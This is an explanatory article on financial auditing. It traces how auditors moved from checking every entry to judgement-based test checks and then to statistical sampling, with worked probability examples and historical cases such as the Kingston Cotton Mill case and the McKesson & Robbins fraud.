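# From full examination to sampling and data analytics in financial auditing

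## What a financial audit checks and how items are chosen

In a financial audit, an outside accountant, the auditor, examines an organisation's accounts and gives a written opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. Shareholders and lenders want that opinion because the accounts measure the performance of the managers who prepare them. A large company records millions of transactions a year, too many for any team to check against the paperwork by hand. Early auditors checked every entry. Later auditors used their judgement to choose which portions to test, then drew statistical samples from the middle of the twentieth century onwards. Auditors now also run software over whole ledgers.

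### From a sale to the financial statements

Suppose a furniture maker whose financial year ends on 31 March sells chairs to a hotel for £12,000 on 28 March and gives the hotel 30 days to pay. The warehouse ships the chairs with a dispatch note, and the sales office sends an invoice. The dispatch note and invoice are source documents, which Saylor Academy's *The Accounting Cycle* calls the "ultimate proof" that a transaction has taken place.

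A bookkeeper, or more often a program, then enters the sale in the journal, a dated list of transactions. The entry debits £12,000 to receivables (money that customers owe) and credits £12,000 to revenue. Both amounts then go into the ledger, which holds the same information sorted by account. At the end of the year, the company totals the accounts, checks that debits equal credits, and prepares its financial statements from the totals. The £12,000 is now part of revenue in the income statement and, since the hotel has not yet paid, part of receivables in the balance sheet.

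Debits can equal credits even when the books contain a false entry, because a clerk who invents a sale enters both sides of it. To test the sale, an auditor has to follow the chain of records, either back from the ledger to the documents or forward from the documents to the ledger.

### What the auditor's opinion covers

Ernst & Young's report on the telecoms group Vodafone (2026), a typical British example, states the auditor's opinion that the financial statements "give a true and fair view" of the group's affairs at 31 March 2026 and of its loss for the year, and that they comply with the applicable accounting standards and company law. American auditors express much the same judgement in different words. Under *AS 1000*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, a clean opinion means that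 the statements "taken as a whole, are presented fairly, in all material respects". Management prepares the accounts and remains responsible for them, while the auditor is responsible only for the opinion.

That opinion rests on what both countries call reasonable assurance, a high level of confidence that stops short of certainty. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, explains why auditors can't be certain in its *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 200* (2022). Accounts contain estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, and several answers may be acceptable however long the auditor works. Managers may withhold information. People can collude to forge documents, and auditors are not trained to authenticate documents and have no legal power of search. Users also want the report while it is still useful and at a reasonable cost, although the FRC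 does not accept difficulty or expense as a reason to skip a procedure that has no alternative. Ernst & Young similarly warned Vodafone's shareholders that its work was no guarantee and that it was more likely to miss a fraud than an honest error, because fraud may involve deliberate concealment.

In the FRC's view, the later discovery of a large misstatement does not by itself show that the auditor broke the standards. This rule is convenient for auditors, but it rightly bases the judgment of a failed audit on the work they did and whether the results should have satisfied them.

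### Misstatement and materiality

A misstatement is a difference, caused by error or fraud, between what the accounts report and what they should report. Examples include leaving out a sale, recording it in the wrong year, or putting it under the wrong heading. Auditors look only for material misstatements, meaning those large enough, alone or together, to change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts.

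The FRC requires auditors of certain companies to publish the materiality threshold they used. Ernst & Young set Vodafone's 2026 threshold at €270 million, about 2.5% of a measure of adjusted earnings. The year before, it had used 2.0% and arrived at €215 million. At 2.0%, the 2026 figure would have been about €216 million, so nearly the whole increase came from the auditor's choice of percentage. Ernst & Young explained the higher percentage by the completion of large changes to the group and the stability of the business. At the much smaller Zotefoams, a British maker of foam materials, the auditor set 2025 materiality at £1,023,000, or 5% of profit before tax. The furniture maker's £12,000 sale is far below both thresholds, and it would take 86 invented sales of that size to exceed the one at Zotefoams.

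Auditors use a lower figure when they test a single population, the whole set of records about which they want to draw a conclusion, because misstatements in different populations can add up. If three of Vodafone's balances each overstated profit by €100 million, none would reach €270 million alone, but the total would. The largest misstatement an auditor will accept in one population is the tolerable misstatement. British firms set it using performance materiality (at most €200 million for Vodafone, and less for many of its subsidiaries). A smaller tolerable misstatement requires a larger sample, and the auditor of NCC Group, a British cyber security company, reported using performance materiality to determine sample sizes.

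Whether a misstatement is material depends on more than its size. Under the US Supreme Court's test, which PCAOB's *AS 2810* repeats, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. A small misstatement can meet that test if it turns a loss into a profit, keeps the company within the terms of a loan, or triggers a manager's bonus. A small illegal payment can also meet it if it could lead to a large liability.

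### The questions asked of a balance

To check whether a receivables balance is right, an auditor has to answer several questions, each of which needs its own evidence. PCAOB's *AS 1105* describes these as assertions that management makes, explicitly or implicitly, when it presents the accounts.

To test existence, the auditor checks whether the items in the records are real. Here, that means checking whether the hotel received the chairs before 31 March and owes the money. The auditor traces the ledger entry back to the invoice and the dispatch note, or asks the hotel for a confirmation, which is a reply that comes directly from the outside party. The PCAOB considers evidence from a knowledgeable independent source more reliable than evidence from inside the company.

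Valuation concerns the amount. The hotel may confirm that it owes £12,000 and still be close to bankruptcy, in which case the company should carry the debt at less than £12,000. The confirmation is therefore much better evidence that the debt exists than of its value. The PCAOB's list also includes rights and obligations (the company may have sold the debt to a bank) and presentation, which covers how the accounts classify and describe each item.

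Completeness means that nothing is missing, and auditors cannot test it in the usual direction, starting from the records. Suppose the furniture maker shipped 1,000 orders during the year but recorded only 990. An auditor who tests the recorded sales cannot find the ten missing ones, even by checking all 990. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, the auditor instead selects from a source that includes the omitted items. For unrecorded sales, the auditor can take a sample of shipping documents and look for each one in the ledger. For unrecorded purchases, the auditor can check payments made after the year end, which may point to bills the company owed before then. This method works only if the omitted item has left a trace, so it would miss a debt with no document and no payment yet.

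Managers who want to make the accounts look better tend to invent sales and leave out debts. Auditors therefore have most reason to test whether recorded assets and revenue are real (existence) and whether all liabilities are recorded (completeness).

### Tests of controls and tests of details

Companies have their own safeguards, called controls. The furniture maker might require its credit manager to approve every order before the warehouse ships it. In a test of controls, the auditor checks whether that safeguard worked as prescribed, for example by looking for the approval on each of 60 orders. If three orders lack approval, the failure rate in the sample is 5%. The PCAOB suggests that an auditor who plans to rely heavily on a control might tolerate a failure rate of 5% or less, and one who plans to rely on it less, or has other evidence that it works, might tolerate 10% or more.

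A test of details checks individual transactions or balances against evidence. The auditor compares the £12,000 in the ledger with the invoice, the dispatch note and the hotel's reply, and measures any difference in pounds.

The two tests can give different results. An order without an approval may still be a genuine sale at the right price, so the PCAOB expects misstatements to be rarer than control failures. Conversely, managers who collude or override the controls can attach every required approval to a sale that never took place. Some controls leave nothing to sample, such as having one person handle cash while another keeps the records, so the auditor has to watch and ask questions. Strong controls allow an auditor to test fewer details, a trade-off later expressed as a formula in the audit risk model.

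### Three ways to choose items

For either kind of test the auditor has to decide which items to look at, and PCAOB standards allow three ways of doing it.

An auditor can examine every item in a population. This works well when the population consists of a few large items, such as a property company's buildings, or when software can apply the procedure effectively to every record.

Selecting specific items means testing everything with a chosen characteristic, such as all invoices above a certain amount or all entries that look odd. Items that an auditor always tests, usually because they are large or look risky, are called key items. At Vodafone, Ernst & Young focused on manual journal entries made when consolidating the group's accounts, large or unusual transactions, and entries containing key words that could indicate interference by management. This may be the best way to find fraud,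 but the results apply only to the items tested. If 10 of 40 suspicious entries are wrong, the 25% rate cannot be used to estimate the error rate among the thousands of entries that did not look suspicious.

Sampling lets an auditor draw conclusions about items that nobody has examined. The auditor tests only some of the items, gives every item a chance of being selected, and projects the result to the rest. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor takes every twentieth item from a population of 1,000, or 50 items, and finds overstatements of $3,000. Since the sample is one-twentieth of the population, the projected overstatement is 20 × $3,000 = $60,000. The auditor compares the projection with the tolerable misstatement, allowing for the chance that the sample understates the true figure. If the tolerable misstatement is $50,000, a projection of $10,000 is reassuring, but one of $45,000 is not,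 because the true figure could easily be above $50,000.

An auditor often combines these approaches, testing every invoice above a cut-off, unusual ones below it, and a sample of the rest. The auditor excludes the first two groups from the population to be sampled, then adds the misstatements found in them to the misstatement projected for the rest. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, which covered the methods of seven large British firms in the 2022/23 inspection cycle, reported that sampling was still prevalent despite the arrival of data analytics.

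### Sampling risk and non-sampling risk

Sampling risk is the chance that testing a sample leads to a different conclusion than testing the whole population would. An auditor may draw 60 invoices at random, find all of them correct, and accept a balance even though several hundred other invoices are wrong. A sample can also make correct accounts look wrong. The PCAOB treats this second error mainly as wasted effort, because the auditor would ordinarily do more work and discover the mistake. Accepting a wrong balance is more serious because nothing prompts the auditor to check it again.

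Non-sampling risk is the chance that the auditor reaches a wrong conclusion for any reason unrelated to sampling. For example, the auditor may pick the right invoice, compare it with a forged dispatch note, and accept the invoice as genuine.

Sampling risk shrinks as the sample grows and disappears when the auditor examines everything. A larger sample does not reduce non-sampling risk. The PCAOB points out that an auditor may apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material misstatement.

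### The chance of finding at least one bad item

Simple probability shows how much a random sample is likely to catch. Let *p* be the share of bad items in a large population and *n* the number of items the auditor draws. A single draw produces a good item with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* draws produce good items with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In every other case the sample contains at least one bad item, so

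P(at least one bad item) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of items are bad, a random sample of 60 has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) of including at least one of them. In the other 55% of cases, the auditor sees only clean items.

| Share of bad items | Sample of 60 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% |

For a given sample size, the chance of catching a bad item depends mainly on how rare bad items are. The size of the population hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. If the population has only 1,000 items, ten of them bad, a random sample of 60 catches at least one bad item about 46% of the time, compared with 45% for a very large population with the same share of bad items. Samples of this size are good at detecting an error that recurs throughout the records but poor at detecting a handful of false entries. If one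 invoice in 10,000 is fraudulent, a random sample of 60 will include it 0.6% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every bad item in the sample. If the auditor recognises only a fraction *d* of them, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − *dp*)ⁿ. For example, if 1% of items are bad and the auditor samples 60, recognising only half of the bad ones lowers the chance from 45% to 26%. If the bad items are forged so well that the auditor recognises none of them, the chance is zero even if the auditor examines the whole population.

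The formula also does not measure how much money the errors involve. One bad invoice in a hundred might account for a trivial part of a balance or for most of it. An auditor who finds no bad items still needs to know how many there could be, which statisticians estimate using confidence limits.

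## From checking every entry to test checks, 1840s to 1940s

Auditors worked for about a century without any such calculation. By the 1840s, railways had become the largest companies in Britain. After that decade's investment mania, frauds and misleading accounts came to light, which led Parliament to ask what an audit should consist of. In 1849 a House of Lords committee under Lord Monteagle said that the auditor should compare the entries in the books with the vouchers (the receipts and other papers behind each payment) and find out who had authorised each payment and whether it was legal. *Auditing*, Maltby and Chandler's survey of historical writing on the subject, finds it unclear whether the committee was describing what auditors already did or what it wanted them to do.

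### How a detailed audit worked

Matthews (2006), who collected the recollections of British accountants through interviews and questionnaires, describes a "bookkeeping audit" that was typical from Victorian times until the 1960s. It consisted mainly of vouching and of checking postings and castings, and the auditor often also did a fair part of the client's accounting.

To vouch a payment, the auditor's clerk found the supplier's receipt, compared its date, name and amount with the entry in the cash book, and ticked the entry. This could expose a payment that had no receipt or that the cashier had entered at more than the supplier received.

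A posting is an entry copied from the cash book or sales book into a ledger account. The audit clerk compared each posting with the original entry and ticked both. At this stage, the clerk would catch a bookkeeper who had credited one customer's payment to another customer's account.

Casting, or adding up a column of figures, could catch a theft that vouching missed. Suppose a cashier takes £10 from the till and then overstates the total of the payments column by £10. The cash book now agrees with the money left in the till, and every payment in it has a genuine receipt. Only someone who adds the column again will find the difference.

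Firms kept track of all this in an audit notebook. Dicksee's *Auditing* (1909), the American edition of the standard English textbook, describes one with ruled columns where each clerk entered the date and his initials beside every piece of work, so that his employer could see who was responsible. The American manual *Duties of the Junior Accountant* also covers checking totals, vouching entries and using a system of check-marks.

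Some Victorian auditors checked everything. Edwards and West (2021), in *The Problematical Nature of Auditor Independence*, studied what contemporaries called the "continuous audit", in which an accountant worked through the books during the year rather than at its end. (The term now refers to automated testing.) At the London & North Western Railway in 1850, the accountant James Coleman reported that over six months he had "carefully checked every item of receipt and expenditure". At the Chester Savings Bank in 1857, John Jones came every week and compared each entry in the cash book with the depositor's account in the ledger. But at the railway's main stores depots, in Wolverton and Crewe, Coleman instead tested "the system in operation".

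Edwards and West argue that this work mostly served the directors by checking their clerks' honesty. Francis Pixley, who wrote the first auditing textbook, complained that many directors thought auditors were there to protect them from their employees, and were surprised to hear that the auditor's duty was to examine the directors' own accounts for the shareholders. Ticking and casting suited the directors' purpose well, because a dishonest clerk usually controls one book, and the auditor can compare it with another that someone else keeps. Such a comparison is less likely to expose a dishonest director, who may control all the books.

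### Cost, volume and internal check

A continuous audit was expensive. The Bristol & Exeter Railway paid £200 for one in 1857 and the Capital & Counties Bank £300 in 1883, when the average wage was below £50 a year. The chairman of the London & Westminster Bank told a meeting in 1879 that such an audit would be impossible there and would involve an enormous amount of labour for no practical result. He had an interest in saying so, but a rough calculation supports his claim about the labour. If a clerk needs ten seconds to find, compare and tick an entry, a million entries take about 2,800 hours, or 58 weeks at 48 hours a week.

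Brown and Salquist (1972), in *Some Historical Auditing Milestones*, attribute the change mainly to the growth of companies. Once a business was large enough, checking it in detail was impractical, and auditors could realistically test only a portion. Managers of large companies could no longer watch over everything themselves either, so the companies needed their own safeguards.

Internal check was the safeguard that mattered most to auditors. It divided duties among clerks so that one clerk's work automatically tested another's. In a simple version, one clerk opens the post and lists the cheques, a second takes them to the bank, and a third credits the customers' accounts. If the second clerk keeps a cheque, the bank's record will not match the first clerk's list, and he needs a colleague's help to hide the theft.

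An auditor who found such a system could test whether it worked and leave much of the checking of entries to the company. Dicksee's instructions, modelled on a set that an English office had used for many years, begin by having the audit clerk obtain a list of everyone with authority to receive money, pay it or order goods. The clerk also notes how the company checks its own bills and reports whether it does so systematically, before turning to the entries. He must check every posting in the general ledger, which holds the main accounts, but compare only "a portion" of the bank deposits with the cash book. For the individual customers' and suppliers' accounts, he asks his employer how far to go. For stock, the instructions require him to see that the heads of departments have signed the stock sheets and that the totals reach the accounts correctly, but not to look at the stock itself.

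By 1912, according to Dicksee, a company's own staff carried out continuous checking more often than outside auditors did. Edwards and West suggest two reasons but cannot say which mattered more. Companies found it cheaper to use their own employees, and leading accountants wanted to look more independent of management than they could while doing routine checking on its behalf. Of the 289 newspaper references to continuous audits that Edwards and West collected for 1849 to 1900, only 76 come from the last two decades. This decline fits Dicksee's observation, but it is weak evidence of how many such audits took place, since newspapers may have lost interest in them.

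### Testing a month or a block of pages

In a test check, auditors examined a portion of the records that they chose by judgement. They usually chose a block, such as every payment in March, fifty consecutive pages of the sales book, or all customers whose names began with certain letters.

Testing entries in blocks suited the work because an auditor who takes whole pages can check the addition of each column, which isn't possible when picking every twentieth entry. By following a complete month, the auditor can also check that totals were carried correctly from the daily books to the ledger, and by examining a run of numbered vouchers, can see whether any are missing. If the auditor checks every entry in March and finds no errors, there is good evidence that the March entries are correct.

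The result is evidence about the other eleven months only if they resemble March. That assumption may be reasonable when the same clerks followed the same procedure all year, since a clerk who misunderstands a discount will probably get it wrong every month. It is a poor assumption for theft, which may begin when a new cashier arrives or a supervisor goes on holiday.

Suppose a company has 12,000 purchase invoices, 1,000 in each month, and 100 of them are false. Assume that the auditor recognises a false invoice on seeing it. The chance of finding at least one then depends on how the auditor chooses and on where the false invoices are:

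| What the auditor examines | False invoices spread evenly over the year | All false invoices in one month |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 invoices from one month, picked at random | 100% | 8% |
| 60 invoices picked at random from the whole year | 39% | 39% |
| 1,000 invoices picked at random from the whole year | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When the false invoices are all in one month, testing a block of 1,000 invoices is much less likely to find any of them than testing a random selection of 60. The block covers only one month out of twelve, so the auditor has a one-in-twelve chance, or about 8%, of picking the right month. Even that assumes the auditor chooses the month at random. If the auditor tests December every year and the cashier knows it, the cashier can keep the false invoices out of December and the chance falls to zero.

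### What English courts required in the 1890s

An 1885 judgment declared that an auditor must verify every item, by vouchers or otherwise, before passing it. Pixley's 1881 textbook also called for auditors to examine all of a company's transactions, and its 1910 edition still did. In two cases in the 1890s, the Court of Appeal required less of auditors.

The London and General Bank had lent heavily, on poor security, to companies connected with its own promoters. Its auditor explained the danger in a detailed report to the directors. He told the shareholders only that the value of the assets depended on realisation, meaning what they would fetch. The bank paid a dividend it had not earned, and then failed. In 1895 the court held the auditor liable for the dividend. It said he had to take reasonable care to discover the company's true position and then tell the shareholders what it was, and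 that a hint that might have led them to ask questions was not enough.

Lord Justice Lindley added that an auditor does not guarantee the accounts, and that what counts as reasonable care depends on the circumstances. Where nothing arouses suspicion, he said, very little inquiry is enough. He believed that businessmen in practice choose a few cases haphazardly, see that they are right, and assume that similar ones are too. An appeal judge had thus accepted test checking as reasonable, provided the auditor did more once something looked wrong.

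In the Kingston Cotton Mill case, decided in 1896, the mill's manager had overstated the quantity and value of its stock of cotton and yarn for several years, which made a failing business look profitable. The auditors took the figures from certificates he signed, and the balance sheet disclosed this. They could have tested the figures without entering the warehouse. If a mill starts the year with 100 bales of cotton, buys 500 and uses 520, it should have 80 left, so a certificate for 200 would need explaining. But the court cleared the auditors. It held that taking stock was not part of an auditor's duty and that auditors could rely on a trusted official unless they had grounds for suspicion. Lord Justice Lopes described the auditor as a watchdog, not a bloodhound, a phrase the profession has quoted ever since.

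According to the historian Christopher Napier, whom Maltby and Chandler cite, judges in such cases did not want to ask more of auditors than of part-time directors. The ruling also reinforced existing practice, because the court measured care by what competent auditors did, and auditors who knew that a signed certificate would protect them in court had little reason to do more. An auditor who followed Dicksee's instruction to look for signatures on the stock sheets would have satisfied the judges in Kingston Cotton Mill but would not have exposed the manager.

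### Were test checks samples?

Historians disagree about whether these early tests had anything to do with sampling. Michael Power argued in 1992 that they did not, because the auditors had no concept of choosing a portion that would represent the whole. According to Maltby and Chandler's summary of Power's account, auditors had tested selectively for some thirty years before textbooks discussed the practice, and scientific sampling later made respectable what they already did to save money. Toh's *The Changing Constellations of Audit Quality* (2016) reports that Matthews disagrees and presents evidence that "testing" and "sampling" differ only in name.

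One case that Edwards and West found is the Liverpool Savings Bank, where the auditor J. C. Stead attended twice a week and in one year examined 11,226 of some 81,000 passbooks, or about 14%. An 1888 account of the work said that this proportion gave "a very fair indication of the whole". Seven years later, Lindley described the same inference when he remarked that people check a few cases and assume that others like them are correct. Either statement makes it hard to conclude that Victorians had no idea of a part standing for the whole, so Matthews has the stronger case on that point.

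But Power is right that something was missing. Neither statement gives a rule for choosing a portion that would resemble the rest, or an estimate of how far off the result might be. Stead may have seen the passbooks of whichever depositors came in, and a clerk could have been robbing just those who seldom did. The 14% would then have been a poor guide to the other 86%, and no one could have told this from the number examined. Whichever word is used, the methods differ, because an auditor who draws at random can calculate the sampling risk, while one who picks a month or takes what is to hand can only judge it.

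### From detailed to test audits in the United States

American auditors followed the British at first. Robert Montgomery, who edited the American version of Dicksee's book, wrote in 1905 that his profession was fortunate to have the best English practice as a guide. Around the turn of the century, American accountants were moving from what they called detailed audits, which covered every transaction, to test audits, which covered only some.

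According to Brown and Salquist, bankers pressed companies to have their balance sheets certified after credit problems in the early 1900s. A banker deciding on a loan cares more about whether the borrower's assets exist than about whether a clerk copied each entry correctly. In 1917 the Federal Reserve Board, the American central bank, published guidelines for such audits. A committee of the American Institute of Accountants revised them in 1929 and made evaluating internal control a regular part of the work.

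Maltby and Chandler point out that later research found a much less orderly development than the steady progress from checking everything to testing intelligently that R. Gene Brown described in an influential 1962 article. British practice did not change at the same pace as American practice. Matthews found that vouching, posting and casting remained typical in Britain until the 1960s. In both countries, auditors still spent most of their effort on a company's own papers. American guidance before 1939 treated writing to customers and attending the stock count as optional.

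### McKesson & Robbins

McKesson & Robbins was one of the largest drug wholesalers in the United States, with shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Its president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, a twice-convicted swindler. Three of his brothers, also using false names, helped him, two of them as employees of the company.

The fraud ran through a department that supposedly traded in crude drugs, the raw materials for medicines. The trade did not exist, and the outside firms were inventions or fronts that Musica controlled. On paper, the company bought the drugs from five Canadian suppliers, which stored them in their own warehouses. W. W. Smith & Company then sold them to foreign customers and arranged shipment straight from Canada. Manning & Company, described as a Montreal banking house, paid the suppliers and collected from the customers. One of Musica's brothers produced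 the outside firms' paperwork, while the others handled the matching records inside the company.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of listed companies, reported the amounts in 1940. The balance sheet at the end of 1937 showed total assets of about $87 million, of which about $19 million were fictitious. The fictitious assets included $10 million of stock, $9 million of receivables and $75,000 of cash. The accounts for that year also included about $18 million of false sales and $1.8 million of false gross profit. Over the years the brothers took out roughly $3 million in real money, much less than they had invented, because most of the payments for imaginary drugs came back as receipts from imaginary customers.

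The company's treasurer, Julian Thompson, found the fraud in 1938. He wondered why the crude drug business always put its profits into more stock and never produced any cash. His inquiries led to W. W. Smith. The scandal became public in December, and Musica shot himself within days.

Price Waterhouse had audited the company throughout and given clean opinions. Its staff compared recorded purchases and sales with invoices and other documents, and tested the prices and arithmetic on the stock lists. For the quantity and condition of the stock, they accepted signed statements from managers, much as the auditors of the Kingston Cotton Mill had four decades earlier. In line with normal practice, they did not visit the Canadian warehouses or write to the customers who supposedly owed $9 million.

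Checking every internal document would probably not have helped if the auditors had only ticked each one off. The invented stock and receivables came to more than a fifth of the company's assets, so even a small random sample of its stock or its customers' accounts would very likely have included false items. But the auditors had almost no chance of recognising them, because the same family had made the order, invoice and record of payment for each false purchase, and these agreed with one another. Internal check also failed, because the brothers were working together under the company's president.

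However, the papers could have raised suspicion. The SEC criticised Price Waterhouse for a lack of vigilance and curiosity about the evidence it had, as well as for the limits of accepted procedure. A sceptical auditor might have asked Thompson's question about the missing cash, or looked into who the suppliers were. A clerk checking thousands of vouchers at ten seconds each is not well placed to give the different kind of attention this required. Price Waterhouse returned more than $500,000 in fees.

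The American Institute of Accountants responded quickly. Brown and Salquist record that a special committee published *Extensions of Auditing Procedure* in May 1939, and that the institute then made the committee permanent. If stock was material, auditors now had to attend the count where practicable, to watch how the company's staff did it and test the results. If receivables were material, they had to confirm them directly with customers.

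A visit to the Canadian warehouses would have exposed Musica, because there were no drugs in them. Confirmations would have been less certain to expose him, because they depend on a genuine address, and the brothers already used mailing addresses in Canada to make their invented firms look real. An auditor who took a customer's address from the company's files might have received a prompt and satisfactory reply from the fraudsters. The new rules also did not specify how many customers to write to or how much of the stock to count, and auditors continued to decide this by judgement.

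## How statistical sampling entered auditing, 1949 to 1963

Like auditors deciding how many customers to write to, factory inspectors had to judge thousands of items by examining a few. By the end of the Second World War, the inspectors had a method based on probability theory, and some accountants began asking whether it would work on ledgers.

### From munitions to ledgers

Walter Shewhart, a physicist and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, set out the principles of statistical quality control in a 1931 book. His main tool, the control chart, helps managers distinguish ordinary variation in a production line from a fault with a specific cause. During the Second World War he advised the War Department on ammunition and, as Toh recounts, led work on the American Standards Association's Z1 standards for quality control (1941 and 1942). A national programme of courses based on the standards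 trained 7,553 people.

Inspecting every shell was slow, and test-firing a shell destroyed it. In acceptance sampling, an inspector instead drew a random sample from each lot and accepted the lot if the sample contained no more than a set number of defective items. Statisticians at Columbia University developed a variant called sequential sampling, in which the inspector decided as the results came in whether to accept the lot, reject it or keep sampling.

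A few accountants had already tried to apply probability to their own tests. Carter (1951), in *An Investigation of the Applications of Statistical Method to the Auditing of Sales*, traces the idea to a 1933 article by Lewis Carman, who calculated the chance of catching at least one false entry. If a set of records contains 20 false entries, a random 15% of the records will include at least one of them about 19 times in 20. An auditor does not know how many false entries there are, however, and in 1942 Robert Prytherch suggested starting from the amount of money at stake. In his example of 400 purchases averaging $200, false entries totaling $4,000 would number about 20, and a random sample of 60 would have about a 96% chance of including one. The method's weakness is that it assumes false entries are of average size. If one false entry accounted for the whole $4,000, the same sample would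 have only a 15% chance of including it.

Interest in statistical sampling grew after the war. Lawrence Vance, an accountant turned academic, presented a paper on the subject in 1947. In 1949 the *Journal of Accountancy* asked the statistician John Neter to examine whether statistical methods could make auditors' tests "more useful, more certain, faster and less costly". Neter discussed sequential sampling but pointed out that auditors had no agreed rule for deciding which errors made a transaction unacceptable. Vance published a book on the method in 1950.

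Practising auditors also complained about test checks. Bowles (1951), a partner in the accounting firm Lybrand, Ross Bros. & Montgomery, described the problems in *Minimum Standards for Testing and Sampling Procedures*. If the time budgeted for a 5% test ran out at 4%, auditors might barely glance at the remaining items. They almost never chose February as a test month, partly because they were still busy with the December accounts then. Some left coloured pencil ticks in the books every year, from which any interested clerk could tell what the next audit would probably cover. Bowles added that the size of a test could depend on the fee, on illness or on the auditor's mood.

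### Attribute sampling step by step

Attribute sampling estimates how often something, such as a missing approval, occurs in a population. Suppose the furniture maker shipped 12,000 orders during the year and the auditor wants to test the control that requires the credit manager's approval.

The auditor first defines a deviation, which here is any order without an approval dated before shipment. The auditor also has to decide in advance how to classify unclear cases. An order with missing paperwork, for example, should count as a deviation, because the auditor has no evidence that anyone approved it.

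The auditor next sets a tolerable rate, which is the highest deviation rate at which they would still rely on the control, and a confidence level, which is how often the method's upper limit will be at or above the true rate. This example uses 5% and 95%. In *Toward Standards for Statistical Sampling* (1972), Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Haskins & Sells described a draft American standard that allowed maximum reliance on a control if the upper limit was no more than 5% at 95% confidence.

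The auditor then numbers the orders from 1 to 12,000 and uses a table of random digits to choose which ones to examine. This gives every order the same chance of selection, whatever month it comes from and however easy it is to find.

To work out how many orders to draw, suppose that the true deviation rate is exactly 5%. The chance that all *n* orders in the sample have proper approval is then 0.95ⁿ. The auditor wants a sample large enough that this happens no more than 5% of the time:

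0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 orders. If the true rate is 5%, the chance of a clean sample is 5.1% with 58 orders and 4.8% with 59. If the rate is higher, the chance is lower still. An auditor who finds no deviations in 59 orders can therefore conclude that the rate is below 5%, by a method that reaches this conclusion wrongly at most 4.8% of the time.

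The same formula gives a shortcut for small tolerable rates. The number of clean items needed at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the tolerable rate, which gives 60 items for a rate of 5% and 300 for 1%.

If one of the 59 orders lacks approval, the auditor cannot rule out a true deviation rate of 5%, the tolerable limit. At that rate, the auditor would find no deviations 4.8% of the time and exactly one deviation 59 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁸ = 15.1% of the time. About one sample in five (19.9%) would therefore contain one deviation or none.

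To find the upper limit, the auditor looks for the rate *p* at which a result this good would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)⁵⁹ + 59*p*(1 − *p*)⁵⁸ = 0.05

The solution is *p* = 7.8%. The sample's deviation rate is only 1 in 59, or 1.7%, but the auditor has to compare the tolerable rate with the upper limit of 7.8%, which is too high. The table shows the effect of further deviations and how large a sample the auditor would have needed from the start to keep the upper limit below 5%.

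| Deviations found | Upper limit from a sample of 59 | Sample needed for a limit below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.95% | 59 |
| 1 | 7.8% | 93 |
| 2 | 10.3% | 124 |

Extending a sample after finding a deviation raises the risk of accepting a population with too many deviations, because the auditor has two chances to accept it. For example, an auditor might accept the population if 59 orders contain no deviations, but draw another 34 if there is one and accept if those are all clean, treating the result as a sample of 93 with one deviation. If the true rate is 5%, the auditor will accept the population 4.8% of the time on the first sample and another 2.6% of the time after the extension, so the risk is about 7.5% instead of 5%. A plan that allows for extra draws has to include them in the calculation from the beginning.

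With the minimum sample, auditors also fail to confirm many good controls. If the true deviation rate is only 1%, a sample of 59 contains no deviations about 55% of the time. In the other 45% of cases, the auditor cannot conclude that the rate is below 5%, even though it is. Auditors who expect an occasional deviation are therefore better off planning a larger sample.

### Trials on real records

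The sequential method that Vance proposed and Bowles explained includes the extra draws in its design. It requires an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable error rate, and limits on the risks of passing bad records and rejecting good ones. In one of Bowles's examples, the acceptable rate is 0.1% and the unacceptable rate is 3%. The auditor accepts a 10% risk of passing bad records and a 5% risk of rejecting good ones.

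As the results come in, the auditor compares how likely they would be at each of the two rates, and can accept the records once the results are no more than 0.10/0.95, or 0.105, times as likely at the bad rate as at the good one. A run of 77 items without an error has a 9.6% chance at the bad rate and a 92.6% chance at the good one. The ratio of 0.104 is just low enough, so 77 is the smallest sample that can lead to acceptance. When a colleague asked Bowles whether he really meant that 77 items out of 100 million deserved as much reliance as a million, Bowles replied by asking what percentage of the Pacific the colleague had tested when he dipped his toe in it.

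Carter reproduces Vance's test of the method on the stock records of a small manufacturer of surgical appliances. The records had 1,060 items, and the auditors had found five clerical errors after checking all the totals and a quarter of the multiplications. Vance drew three random samples, using 0.5% as the acceptable error rate and 3% as the unacceptable one. Two of the samples had no errors in the first 89 items, which was enough to accept the records. The third included an error, so he continued to 160 items, found no more, and accepted the records.

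This was the right decision, because five errors in 1,060 items is a rate just under 0.5%. But two of the three samples missed every error, as one would expect when a random sample of 89 items had about a 64% chance of containing none of the five. Vance recognised this limitation and advised checking every item wherever finding each error was essential.

Carter's own trial showed another limitation, that the number of errors reveals little about their size. At a fairly large manufacturer, he sampled 105 of 526 prices that clerks had looked up for parts sales totaling $7,055.82. He found five errors, and Vance's table would have rejected the records after three. But the five errors amounted to only $4.00, or 0.18% of the $2,201.32 in sales he sampled. Carter concluded that auditors should measure errors in dollars, and he calculated an upper limit of 0.45% for the dollar error rate. That limit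 is unreliable because he treated the $2,201 as about 2,200 independent observations. He had examined only 105 items, and all the dollars in one item can be wrong together.

The trials at the Minneapolis-Honeywell Regulator Company were much larger. The company, not its auditors, used sampling to value unfinished goods in its factory. Its statisticians, who already used sampling for quality control, proposed the idea to its sceptical accountants. Sayad (1958), in *Statistical Sampling Techniques and Their Application to Inventories*, drew on an article by the company's chief accountant and on the experience of Haskins & Sells, where Sayad was a partner.

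In 1953 the company compared a random sample of about 500 of the 5,000 items in one department with a full count. The sample's estimate of total value was within 0.1% of the count. The following year the company sampled 3,300 of 37,000 lots, and the result was again within the limits it had set. It then hired the statistician W. Edwards Deming, who had worked with Shewhart, to refine the plan.

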